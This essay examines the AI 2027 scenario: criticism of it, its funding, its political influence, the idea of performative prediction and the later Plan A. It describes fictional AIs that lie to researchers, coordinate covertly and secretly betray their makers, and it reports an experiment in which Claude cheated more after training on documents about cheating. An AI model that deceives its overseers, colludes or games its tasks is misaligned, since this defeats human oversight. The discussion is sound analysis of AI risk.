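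Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the technology industry, makes the more general claim, as Wennerberg reports, that the AI apocalypse is a "science fictional storyline" meant to hype the companies' products and play down their more ordinary harms. AI 2027 does give ordinary harms little room. In July 2027 of the story, OpenBrain starts selling an AI that can do most office work, and Gyges complained that AI 2027 covers the consequences in a few lines, mostly about apps, start-ups and better video games. Late in the year Congress passes some payments for displaced workers, similar to those of the pandemic, but readers learn little about what would happen to them if they lost their wages. The weakest part of Marx's argument is the claim about intentions, which Wennerberg doesn't share. Writers can neglect unemployment without wanting to hide it, and nobody has shown that readers of AI 2027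 came to care less about it.

### The replies

Defenders of AI 2027 usually begin with how Kokotajlo left OpenAI. Futurism quotes Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter who saw the agreement OpenAI gave departing staff. It banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the ban existed. Those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. Time puts his stake at about $2 million, and he estimated it was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

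He may not have lost the money. After Vox published the terms, OpenAI said it had never taken shares back from people who refused to sign and never would, according to Quartz. Gyges thought he probably still owned some. But he expected to lose his shares when he refused, and that is what matters for judging his motives.

He also kept opposing the company. Time reports that he signed a letter with other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, arguing that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. In April 2025, the month AI 2027 came out, he was one of twelve former employees who asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The brief accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission. Less than two weeks later, Fortune reports, he signed an open letter opposing its restructuring. His public opposition that month makes it unlikely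 that he was trying to raise OpenAI's value.

All this is strong evidence that Kokotajlo wasn't selling OpenAI. It does less to answer Gyges, who had already accepted that and argued that someone who quits in protest may disagree with his employer about only one thing. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who has made a small donation to the AI Futures Project, had a better answer. He had talked to Kokotajlo before Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and remembered him having broadly similar views then. He also pointed out that most of the main authors had never worked at a leading AI company. Gyges replied that Kokotajlo could easily have believed in self-improving AI before he took the job, but that the particular path in AI 2027, in which one company much like OpenAI follows much the same strategy, probably didn't predate it. That narrower claim is plausible, and it concerns the part of the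 plot that has held up worst.

AI 2027 could still encourage investment in AI companies even though one of its endings is human extinction, which would be unusual in a sales pitch. That ending gives an individual investor little reason to avoid the shares. He would die whether or not he bought them, so his decision matters only in the futures where people survive, and in those the shares may be worth a fortune. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain is worth $40 trillion. Investors can also believe the scenario's predictions about AI capabilities and ignore the ones about misalignment, or trust the company to solve the problem.

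A government that stopped the company would hurt its investors much more. If AI 2027 doubled investors' estimate of the chance that OpenAI will become worth $8 trillion, but also convinced them that there was a 50% chance of governments stepping in and making the shares worthless, the two effects would cancel out. The frightening ending therefore hurts the companies only if it makes readers expect or demand restrictions. Gyges thought AI 2027 recommended very little, roughly that OpenAI's managers should listen to their safety staff somewhat more. Gyges also thought officials could easily read the story as a warning about China instead.

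Kokotajlo acknowledges that AI companies could find his work useful. He told jasmi.news he was worried that they would put AI 2027 in their investor pitch decks and use the money they raised to go faster. He also expected them to cite it as a reason for cutting corners on safety, arguing that China or a less careful rival would otherwise win. He said that this criticism "does keep me up at night a bit".

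He gave two reasons for publishing anyway. He thinks the companies are looking for excuses to do what they already want and would find another excuse without AI 2027, so the text makes little difference to their fundraising or behaviour. He also thinks the benefits of warning people are far greater than the harm. He compared keeping quiet to noticing that a bus is heading for a cliff and telling nobody, in case the driver hears and accelerates.

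AI companies can write their own optimistic essays, and Kokotajlo says it is an open secret that many of their staff expect something like AI 2027 to happen. But investors know that a company's predictions about its own future are partly salesmanship. They have less reason to distrust the same prediction from Kokotajlo, who was ready to give up $2 million so that he could criticise OpenAI. That willingness is the best evidence of his sincerity, and it would also make his story more useful in a pitch to investors.

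His two reasons are also slightly at odds, because he expects the same text to matter a lot to the public and hardly at all to investors. Both could be true, since investors in AI companies had already heard a lot about superhuman AI and most other people hadn't. But he offered no evidence about either audience, and his bus analogy assumes that the passengers can reach the brakes.

Neither Kokotajlo nor Gyges points to a company that has used AI 2027 to raise money or lobby a government. Kokotajlo feared that this would happen, and Gyges argued that the story would make an excellent pitch, not that OpenAI had used it as one. It is reasonable to guess that AI 2027 could help AI companies, but showing that it has would take evidence such as an investor presentation that cites the scenario or a lobbying paper that uses its account of the Chinese threat.

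### Who pays for the work

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, has certainly used the scenario to raise money. In an appeal on Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects, it told potential donors that the scenario had attracted about a million visitors, a *New York Times* article and praise from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It sought between $1.9 million and $4.7 million to hire up to five people and keep operating until the end of 2026.

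By September 2025 the AI Futures Project had received most of that. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, gave $1.44 million and promised to match the next $500,000 in donations. Private donors gave $3.05 million, about two-thirds of the total. On its current website, the project says its money comes mainly from the fund and "a major individual donor", whom it doesn't name. Neither account mentions money from an AI company or supports Gyges's speculation that the project might do contract work on AI safety for OpenAI.

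Because the project's largest individual donor is unnamed, nobody outside the project can check whether that person owns shares in AI companies. This has also led to guesswork. Gyges named a famous early investor in OpenAI as the likely donor, mainly because the slowdown ending includes a friendly joke about him, but the joke is not evidence that he donated.

One member of the original team, Jonas Vollmer, had a financial tie to the industry. He ran communications and operations, and according to the AI Futures Project's 2025 team page, he also helped manage Macroscopic Ventures, an AI venture fund and philanthropic foundation. Such a fund does better when AI companies become more valuable. Vollmer commented on drafts and helped run the tabletop exercises and build the website, but he didn't write the scenario, and the current team page no longer lists him.

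Most of the other ties are to charities that work on AI safety. Lauren Mangla, the managing director, came from Constellation, an AI safety research centre. Nicole Sanna, the chief of staff, had worked for EA Funds, which makes grants for effective altruists. Romeo Dean and Brendan Halstead had been fellows at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The project's staff and donors come largely from a community that believes advanced AI is dangerous, and the project would probably lose much of its income if the team decided that such AI was harmless or fifty years away. This gives it a much clearer interest in alarming people than in enriching OpenAI. In December 2025 the team did publish later dates, against that interest, but it already had most of the money it needed.

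The project's donors knew that they were funding influence as well as research. The Manifund appeal listed meetings with members of Congress, exercises for senior officials in Washington and a policy "playbook" for the American government among the project's likely priorities. Nanda wrote that he thought the team could win public and political attention, and that he would be more optimistic if it hired someone with lobbying experience. There is nothing improper about raising money partly to be heard by governments, and the project did so openly, but the fact is relevant to anyone who reads AI 2027 as a neutral forecast.

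### The accusation from the other side

In September 2026 critics used ties of this kind to attack people who warned about AI. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a thread on X about the dangers of AI, which had 173 million views within weeks. Lawmakers began to call for regulation, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk endorsed finding ways to pace the development of the most advanced AI. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes how accounts on X responded by claiming that the people warning about AI belonged to a paid campaign. Some said its purpose was to spread left-wing or globalist politics, others to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

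Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting these claims. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", criticising METR, or arguing that existing liability law makes new rules unnecessary. Posts in all nine categories rose sharply just after Coxon's resignation. Much of the posting came from accounts with links to the White House, to political groups close to the industry such as Leading the Future, and to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds some of that political work.

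This is fair evidence that industry groups promoted the accusation, but not that they created it. Johnston picked the accounts because they were pushing these claims, so his figures don't show what share of the backlash came from the industry. Nine arguments could have risen at once because of coordination, or because the same very famous thread annoyed many people separately. He also found heavy posting from commentators with no known ties to the industry, and a few on the left who, like Marx, think the warnings are industry hype. Johnston plainly sides with the groups under attack, but he concedes that many well-funded organisations are trying to get their message about AI risk to the public and deserve scepticism for it. His complaint that the accusation fits the accusers equally well is reasonable, but it doesn't clear either side.

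Critics who see a plot to entrench the leading companies could find some support in AI 2027. In the story's July 2027, the trailing American companies ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain, but they fail because OpenBrain has the President's support. In the slowdown ending, however, the government closes those companies' projects and leaves OpenBrain with half the world's AI computing power. The passage that Gyges read as an investor's dream could equally be read as an example of safety fears leading to a state-backed monopoly. AI 2027 presents it as a guess at what a frightened government would do, and its authors' own policy proposals appear separately.

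The backlash counts against the simplest version of the hype charge, that warnings about AI are good advertising for the whole industry. If they were, the industry's political groups would have little reason to spend weeks attacking the people who make them. These groups evidently fear regulation more than they value the publicity. That may not have been true in April 2025, when California's AI safety bill had recently failed and an investor could take AI 2027 seriously without expecting any government to interfere.

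## How publishing a forecast can change what happens

Kokotajlo's worry that companies will quote AI 2027 to investors is a worry that publishing a prediction can change the events it describes. Some predictions, such as a forecast of rain, can't do this. But if a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, its customers withdraw their savings and the bank does fail. The sociologist Robert Merton used that example in 1948 to explain what he called the self-fulfilling prophecy. A self-defeating prophecy prevents what it predicts. For example, if the radio warns of a long queue on the coast road and half the drivers stay at home, the queue doesn't form.

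The AI 2027 team say they don't want their story to come true, but whether publishing it makes that more or less likely depends on what readers do.

### Performative prediction

In 2020 the computer scientist Juan Perdomo and three colleagues formally defined this idea and called it performative prediction. In their definition, the distribution of outcomes, D(θ), depends on the model θ that people are using, whereas ordinary statistics assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes. For example, a bank may predict that a borrower will default, charge him a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and so make the default more likely.

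The paper "Performative Prediction" calls a prediction stable if it is still the best one after people have reacted to it. It calls a prediction optimal if any other prediction, once people had reacted to it, would have had at least as large an error. A stable prediction needn't be optimal, because a forecaster can also reduce her errors by pushing people towards an outcome that is easy to predict. So accuracy isn't an entirely neutral goal for a forecaster with a large audience.

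The chance of an event that people could prevent depends on how likely they are to act and how much acting would help:

chance of event = (chance of action × chance of event given action) + (chance of no action × chance of event given no action)

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the chance of an AI takeover is 60% if governments do nothing and 20% if they slow AI development. If there is a 10% chance that they slow it, the overall chance of a takeover is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 56%. A warning that raised the chance of government action to 50% would lower the chance of a takeover to 40%. A takeover could still happen, but that would not show that the warning had been useless.

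Readers can also respond to a forecast by racing. An official who reads that superhuman AI is close may decide that their country must build it first. If the resulting race raised the chance of an AI takeover to, say, 80%, publishing the forecast would have helped make a takeover more likely.

| | Governments slow AI (20% risk) | Governments race (80% risk) | Neither (60% risk) | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
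| No forecast | 10% | 0% | 90% | 56% |
| Forecast that people heed | 50% | 0% | 50% | 40% |
| Forecast that sets off a race | 20% | 50% | 30% | 62% |

In the last row, the forecast doubles the chance that governments slow down but still increases the overall risk. With these numbers, slowing down lowers the risk by 40 points and racing raises it by 20, so the forecast does harm if it raises the chance of racing by more than twice as much as the chance of slowing down. People who disagree about whether AI 2027 did harm mostly disagree about the real numbers, which nobody knows.

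A forecaster who expects people to listen also has to choose which probability to publish. Suppose that governments never race and that the chance they act equals the published probability, p, so a more alarming forecast makes action more likely. The true chance is then 0.6 − 0.4p. If the forecaster publishes 60%, the true chance falls to 36%. If she publishes 20%, governments are less likely to act and the true chance is 52%. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is about 43%, where p = 0.6 − 0.4p.

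This problem is harder for AI 2027 because its story includes officials' decisions. If reading the story leads officials to act differently, the prediction will be wrong because the warning worked. A forecaster aiming for accuracy would have to include the effects of publication in the story unless she expected them to be small.

### Huang's objection

Shortly after AI 2027 came out, Saffron Huang, a researcher on Anthropic's societal impacts team, posted that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She thought the authors' emphasis on their credentials would make the story seem nearly inevitable, especially to people who hadn't thought much about AI. She asked why, if they really hoped it wouldn't happen, they didn't draw attention to the points where people could change it.

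Huang told Jessica Dai of Reboot, which publishes essays on technology and power, that AI 2027 reads as though a train were moving forward and nobody's decisions affected it. Their conversation was published as *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. Huang works on the social effects of AI and found nothing in the scenario that she could act on. In the story, AI simply spreads through the economy, but in reality managers have to decide to replace people. The story's AI safety researchers hand their work to AIs without enough checks, although they are the people most afraid of misaligned AI. A friend of Huang's who works in AI safety found AI 2027 depressing.

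The formula makes Huang's objection more precise. A 40% risk could come from 60% without action and 20% with it, or it could be 40% either way. The 40% forecast is equally accurate in both cases, but governments can reduce the risk only in the first. A forecaster who gives only the overall chance, or only the most likely story, leaves out that difference. Accuracy doesn't require leaving it out, since estimating the risk with and without action is also forecasting. Huang's objection is therefore stronger against a single unconditional story than against the pursuit of accuracy.

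AI 2027 includes one comparison of how different choices play out, the fork between its race and slowdown endings. Readers learn that the vote matters, but only the ten members of a committee that doesn't yet exist can cast it. Dai suggested something closer to a "choose your own adventure" book, in which readers could see how different choices lead to different worlds. Huang pointed out that players in the team's war games get this experience, because they act and immediately see what follows, but that readers of the finished story don't.

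The two had expected to be harsher on AI 2027 than they were. Both concluded that making a prediction affects the future, that forecasts should empower people and not demoralise them, and that forecasters' intentions matter because forecasts are so hard to evaluate.

It is easy to accept that predictions have effects but hard to prove it in a particular case. Dai's example was the 2016 American election, when forecasts strongly favoured Hillary Clinton and some of her supporters may have stayed at home because they thought she was certain to win. Dai acknowledged that this was an explanation after the fact and that nobody would admit to it. Huang's example was venture capital, where excitement about a product attracts the money that then makes it succeed.

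The demand that forecasts be empowering is more doubtful. A doctor who expects a patient to die shouldn't predict a recovery to keep his spirits up, and a forecaster who made a bleak future look brighter to encourage readers would be doing a gentler kind of advocacy. But AI 2027 could mark the decisions that matter, as Huang asks, without softening its forecast.

Dai argued that forecasters can game the tests people use to judge them. A forecaster who only wants to be right on average can shift a later forecast to cancel out an earlier mistake, whatever she believes. Dai also expected that if something predicted for November 2025 failed to happen, the response would be that the general trend still held. The team came close to this when it graded its forecast and converted the shortfalls into a slower pace, though it published the shortfalls too. Forecasters' intentions should therefore affect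 how far readers trust the parts they can't check. Intentions matter much less for the forecast's effects, because a prediction can set off a race just as easily whether or not it is sincere.

Huang told Dai how Kokotajlo had answered her post. Kokotajlo said he didn't expect the story to have that much influence. He said the team would later publish a positive vision and policy recommendations, which would make more sense once people understood where things were heading by default. He also assumes there are "no adults in the room", so he preferred a broad public conversation to asking a few powerful people to pull strings. Huang thought he underrated his influence, and asked why the team hadn't waited to release the forecast and the recommendations together.

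Later in 2025 the AI Futures Project posted *What you can do about AI 2027* and *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, but its full plan, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), appeared fifteen months after the forecast. Until then, anyone who read only the story got a detailed account of the danger and very little about what to do. The team defends the delay by saying that the plan took most of a year to write, and that waiting for it would have meant keeping quiet about a danger they thought might be two or three years away.

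Using the image of a bus heading for a cliff, Kokotajlo told jasmi.news, "I think our best hope is getting the bus driver to slam the brakes". He is betting that publicity will raise the chance of slowing down by enough to outweigh any extra racing. Dai compared AI 2027 to a climate scientist writing *The Ministry for the Future*, Kim Stanley Robinson's novel about global warming, and nothing else. The interviewer, Jasmine Sun, defended the story form, replying that she was glad the novel existed because plenty of other people write policy reports.

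### The Vice President's answer

JD Vance, the American Vice President, is the best-documented powerful reader of AI 2027. On 15 May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat published his interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Six days later Douthat released a podcast interview with Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025), in which Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", and added that he hadn't listened to that episode.

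Vance didn't name the paper, and Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, says only that he appeared to refer to AI 2027. There is little doubt he meant it, though, since Douthat had just described his previous guest as prophesying imminent doom from AI.

It is less clear that the paper worried Vance. tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'* (2026), a Croatian article drawing on the Washington Post, reports that Vance admitted he had read AI 2027 and that all of it seriously worried him. But in the interview, he said he was worried about "this stuff" just before he mentioned the paper, after talking about teenagers who prefer chatbots to each other, bank accounts that are no longer secure and AI interfering with communications in space. None of those is the main danger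 in AI 2027, which is AI systems taking control.

Vance also rejected the economics of AI 2027. He said cash machines had not put bank tellers out of work, and that AI would probably let truck drivers sleep more and earn more. When Douthat said this assumed a relatively slow pace of change, Vance agreed. By July 2027 in the story, a company is selling an AI that can do most office work.

Douthat then asked whether the American government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and mentioned the arms race as an obstacle. Vance said he didn't know. If America paused and China didn't, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He also said the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI but the Church was, and he hoped the Pope would provide it.

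Gyges, the blogger who accused AI 2027 of serving OpenAI's interests, took this answer as proof that the story had failed as a warning. Gyges thought most people read it as a story about beating China, because the arms race drives the plot and Alexander's thriller writing distracts from the part about safety. The Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings and only the American one can turn out well, so making AI safe and making sure America wins become the same goal. Gyges thought policymakers would never choose pausing over beating China.

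A reader replied that this was uncharitable. American officials had thought in terms of competition with China for over a decade before AI 2027, and they usually treat a new technology as something to lead in. Given that, the reader thought it remarkable that the Vice President didn't immediately dismiss a pause. His question about whether China would pause too was also reasonable.

Vance's earlier remarks lend this reply some support. In February 2025, two months before AI 2027 came out, he told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. His "I don't know" to Douthat is a softer position. But Douthat had asked about an AI that was already getting out of control, and most politicians would hesitate to say they would carry on regardless. Nobody knows how Vance would have answered before reading the paper, so nobody can tell how much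 it changed his mind.

Vance's fear about a pause supports Gyges's reading better than his refusal to commit himself does. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, America slows down, China doesn't, and America still comes out ahead because it has far more computing power. Vance may not have believed this ending, or he may have remembered the race more clearly than the slowdown, but he came away worried about the kind of pause that succeeds in it.

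### Later signs of influence

Vance sounded more alarmed a year later, but the reporting attributes the change to Anthropic's Mythos model and a White House briefing, and gives AI 2027 no part in it. According to *Anthropic’s Mythos throws White House AI strategy into ‘chaos’* (Gokmen, 2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal, he held a call in April 2026 with the heads of the leading AI companies and told them that models like Mythos, which can find software vulnerabilities on its own, could enable cyberattacks that local governments weren't ready for. Officials asked Anthropic to pause wider access to Mythos for operators of critical digital infrastructure, and the White House considered an order to set up formal oversight of the most advanced models. The report presents this as a shift away from talk of winning the race against China.

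A model that can break into computer systems would probably have alarmed Vance even if he had never heard of AI 2027, especially since he had told Douthat the year before that he feared the end of cybersecurity. The story may still have prepared him to take the briefing seriously. The link to the Pope is easier to trace. *Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Vance praised the Pope's new encyclical on AI as "profound" and as a necessary act of moral leadership. That matches what he had hoped for in Rome, but it is stronger evidence of his faith than of AI 2027's influence on him.

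The AI Futures Project's allies don't claim that AI 2027 moved governments very far. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander credits the scenario with "worldwide fame", but he writes that it is increasingly clear nobody has a plan, and that most suggestions amount to regulating a little more or a little less. In the team's new scenario, the American government changes course after several "Mythos moments", so events rather than forecasts persuade it.

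Kokotajlo seems to expect a scenario to have little effect when it comes out but to give officials ideas they can use in a crisis. tportal quotes him predicting that a president will one day panic about AI, and hoping that ideas like Plan A will already be part of public debate when that happens. This is plausible but hard to test, because a forecast that will never have an effect looks the same for now as one that will have an effect later.

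### Stories as training data

Sun raised another way that AI 2027 could become self-fulfilling. Companies train language models on huge amounts of internet text, so a model trained on many stories about AI turning on people might learn that AIs behave this way.

Kokotajlo thought this objection was much weaker than the one about investors. He told jasmi.news that if scary stories in the training data are enough to make an AI take over, its makers understand it so poorly that something else would probably go wrong anyway. He compared the situation to finding raccoons living in a rocket's machinery. The engineers should take the raccoons out, but still nobody should board the rocket.

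A model first learns to predict text (pre-training), and its developers then reward it for good behaviour and for solving problems (post-training). AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training matters much more. Claude, for example, seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, although most text on the internet comes from people who care less about it. AI Futures Project expects post-training to become more important, and the AI in its story becomes dangerous because its developers reward it for succeeding at difficult tasks.

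In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained one copy of Claude on fake documents saying that Claude constantly cheats at its tasks, and another on documents saying that it never does. The copy that had read about cheating cheated more, which gives some support to the worry that writing about AI misbehaviour can encourage it. But the researchers had added the documents in a separate round of training, which gives them more weight than ordinary internet text, and even simple post-training for good behaviour removed most of the effect. A slight increase remained in one condition, and the researchers didn't explain it.

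The team also argues that one more story is "a drop in the ocean" beside the thousands that already exist, and that companies could remove such stories from the training data if they turned out to matter. It adds that if bad examples do make AIs behave badly, good examples should make them behave well, which would give the companies a useful tool.

These are good reasons not to worry much about a single story, but a reader objected that a model might fall back on characters from its training data in situations that post-training didn't cover, and that a superintelligence would meet many of those. The authors concede that an AI might identify with their story if it proved "eerily accurate", though they don't expect it to. An expert they consulted was more concerned about text describing a particular named model, because later versions might recognise themselves in it. AI 2027 uses invented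 names, which should reduce that risk.

### When people heed a warning

If governments slow AI development and no takeover happens, the AI 2027 team could claim that their warning worked, and their critics could claim that there was never any danger. Public health officials face the same problem. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected that, without further intervention or changes in people's behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 Ebola cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million including unreported cases. Over the whole epidemic, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea recorded fewer than 30,000 cases.

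The condition the CDC had stated didn't hold, so the gap doesn't show that it was wrong. Foreign governments sent money and staff, and West Africans changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. The official count should also be compared with 550,000, because the higher figure included cases that would never have been officially reported. The CDC had published a second projection too, in which about 70% of patients were in treatment centres or other places where they were less likely to infect anyone, and the epidemic would almost have ended by January. Huang thought AI 2027 lacked such a pair of estimates, one with action and one without.

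But the gap between the CDC's projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases and the actual count doesn't show that the CDC was right either. In Liberia, new cases began to fall before most of the foreign treatment centres had opened, largely because local people had already changed their behaviour. Most of them had probably never heard of the projection. It may never have been likely that thousands of people would watch their neighbours die and change nothing, so the 1.4 million was a useful estimate for an unrealistic scenario. Readers can check such a forecast against data from before the response took effect. The CDC had said that Liberia's cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days, and anyone could compare that with the counts for the following weeks.

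*AI 2027* didn't make its forecast conditional on nobody intervening, so a government that intervened early would make it wrong. On the website of *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026), the team now presents *AI 2027* as a prediction of where the race between AI companies leads, a claim that is easier to defend if someone stops the race.

Since August 2026 the team's forecasts have been explicitly conditional on progress running as fast as is feasible. This separates how fast AI could advance from what governments will choose, and the forecasters no longer have to guess their own influence. It also lets them blame any late milestone on somebody's caution, since companies always spend some time on safety tests they could have skipped. To prevent this, the team would have to say in advance how much of a slowdown breaks the condition and how outsiders could recognise one.

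Even with a clear rule, the scores could mislead. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly without interference, and a forecaster correctly puts the chance of fast progress at 50%. Suppose also that governments step in in 80% of the fast cases and none of the slow ones, before anyone can score the forecast. Then 10% of all futures are fast and undisturbed, and 50% are slow. AI advances fast in only one in six of the futures where the forecast can be scored, so a forecaster who was exactly right looks alarmist.

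## Whether the scenario recommends a policy, and how Plan A differs

In one of AI 2027's two endings, a government steps in and humanity survives. Critics who call the scenario advocacy presented as prediction look to that ending for the policy its authors might be promoting, and it does contain a fairly detailed one.

### What the government does in the slowdown ending

After the committee votes to slow down in October 2027, OpenBrain locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, so the copies have to write to each other in English. Once outside researchers catch Agent-4 lying, OpenBrain replaces it with Safer-1, which makes research about 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

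Losing that much speed endangers OpenBrain's lead over China, so the President has the five trailing American companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Their leaders accept a "soft nationalization" in return for a place in the project. A committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, must approve any change to the AI's written rules. Its members can read the logs of one another's conversations with the AI, so none of them can secretly use it to plot against the others.

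The slowdown is brief, delaying superintelligence by about four months, from December 2027 in the race ending to April 2028. In December 2027 China wants both countries to slow down, and diplomats consider a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate, but the countries adopt none of them. Two months later OpenBrain's AI lists the President's options as holding back, racing ahead or making a deal, and he chooses to race. In April some people beg for more time, but OpenBrain goes ahead.

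Government policy does little to bring about the peace that follows. China's AI, which is misaligned, secretly offers to betray its country. The American AI, which happens to be loyal, accepts, and together they draft a treaty that Chinese leaders believe is ordinary.

### A compliment that is also an accusation

A LessWrong commenter who wants AI governance researchers to do more advocacy calls the main text of AI 2027 "an advocacy document" because of its structure, whatever its authors intended. Readers choose between a green button that leads to the good ending and a red one that leads to the bad ending. The website's summary of the good ending starts with the American government, which "centralizes compute and brings in external oversight". The commenter thinks this pushes readers to want the White House to do the same, and that the story is concrete enough for an official such as the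 Vice President to picture himself doing it. The supporting research is on separate pages for readers who are still curious. The commenter considers this approach good practice and wishes other researchers would copy it.

Praise like this is harder to dismiss than an attack, because the commenter has no wish to discredit the authors. But it is still one reader's guess about how others will react. The colours are weak evidence, since almost everyone prefers survival to extinction, and someone can colour extinction red without supporting a policy of handing half the world's AI chips to one company. The stronger part of the argument is that readers see only one set of government measures that works, so anyone who finishes the green ending wanting to know what to do already has a list of measures.

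Kokotajlo and colleagues put a box headed "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation" just above the choice of endings in AI 2027. In it they endorse slowing down over racing, but not the ending as a roadmap, and promise policy proposals "quite different from what is depicted here". In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland warn that taking the trailing companies' datacenters could be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if their chief executives resisted, which is not how people usually describe a policy they are promoting.

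Max Harms went further than the authors in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years. He calls the race ending the only realistic path of the two and thinks the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He doesn't object to writing such things, and has done it himself, but he thinks people should understand that it is an exercise in hope.

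Kokotajlo's later remarks support him. In the slowdown ending, researchers have an aligned model about three months after the vote. In a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo was asked why AI companies couldn't solve alignment that quickly with expert AI help. He replied, "Obviously it's gonna take more than three months." AI 2027's lead author evidently doesn't believe that people should count on solving alignment that quickly, which is what saves everyone in the scenario's good ending.

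### Why the likeliest rescue may be a bad plan

Finding the most likely good ending is different from finding the best policy. A writer looking for that ending starts from the futures that go well and asks how most of them got there, while an adviser choosing a policy asks how often each possible decision leads to a good future.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government has a 50% chance of centralising AI in one company and a 2% chance of signing a treaty with its rival. Suppose also that humans keep control in 10% of the futures with centralisation and in 60% of those with a treaty. Humans then keep control through centralisation in 5% of all futures (0.5 × 0.1) and through a treaty in 1.2% (0.02 × 0.6). The writer should choose centralisation because it accounts for about four times as many good futures, but the adviser should choose the treaty because it is six times as likely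 to work if adopted.

The AI 2027 team wrote the green ending by looking for the likeliest way for humans to stay in control. It could therefore be an honest guess about how that might happen and still be terrible advice. The commenter is right that readers can easily miss this, and the box is a weak safeguard because many of them will skip it. But if the team had written the ending to promote a policy, they would presumably have chosen one they liked.

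The authors do, however, openly prefer slowing down to racing, and the plot supports that preference, because the vote to race leads to extinction. So AI 2027 recommends only a general direction. A reader who accepted it would still have to decide who should slow down, for how long, and what to do about China.

### Policy work in the open

Kokotajlo had been making proposals under his own name before AI 2027 appeared. In October 2024 he and Dean Ball, a policy writer with a much more favourable view of rapid AI development, published an article in Time asking AI companies to disclose important new capabilities, publish the goals they train their models to follow and explain why they consider the models safe. They also called for whistleblower protection.

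After AI 2027, the team openly gave advice in *What you can do about AI 2027*, for readers who wanted to help, and *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, for the American government. Then, in AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, they called AI 2027 "a descriptive forecast" and said their next big project would be prescriptive. It would show roughly how they thought the American government should act, and include a "policy playbook" to argue for the recommendations.

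The post also explains why they would write another story. They test a policy by writing a plausible account of a world that adopts it and is better off as a result, a method they call scenario scrutiny. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether each company or government is doing what suits it best given what the others are doing. If nobody can write such a story, the policy is probably flawed, but having one is only a minimum requirement. The team compares this to requiring a blueprint from building firms that bid for a contract, which makes hopeless bids easier to spot but isn't enough to earn a firm the job.

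In one of the post's examples, someone who wants America to beat China to AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do a very wide range of tasks) has to say what America would do next. The post quotes the blogger Gwern, who asks what the winner would do in the year or so before China caught up. In another, someone who wants to retrain office workers has to explain how long the new jobs would last if AI could soon do those too.

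The team also found a fault in their own draft. They wanted America and China to agree to pause before either had a superhuman coder, then realised that much of the technology for checking such an agreement didn't exist yet, so they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology. This changed which policies they considered most urgent, so the exercise was more useful to them than it would have been to a campaigner with a fixed demand.

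Another example makes the forecast and the advice harder to separate. The team uses AI 2027 to test laws that would make AI developers pay for the harm they cause. It concludes that liability misses the most important part of the problem, because the threat of a lawsuit does nothing to settle whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4.

In this argument, the team tests policies against the AI 2027 scenario. They accept that people who worry more about terrorists than about a race could reject the scenario, and that liability might still help as part of a package. They also warn against relying too much on a single story, and say that good policies should work in many possible futures. But policymakers rarely have several detailed futures available. If AI 2027 is the one they know, it will make some policies seem serious and others irrelevant, even though those policies never appear in the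 story.

A reader also objected that asking whether everyone is acting in their own interests assumes that they usually will. The reader thought this hopeless for President Trump, whose tariffs seemed to come more from ego or whim. The authors allow for irrational behaviour as long as the writer explains it. This rule is reasonable, but it doesn't help much with predicting which irrational thing a president will do.

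### The deal in Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the prescriptive scenario, appeared in July 2026. Larsen led the project, with Kokotajlo, Lifland, Dean, Halstead and Greenblatt as co-authors. Alexander wrote some of the text but kept his name off it, partly so that he could discuss it more freely. In their announcement, Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", though they think it is plausible enough to aim for.

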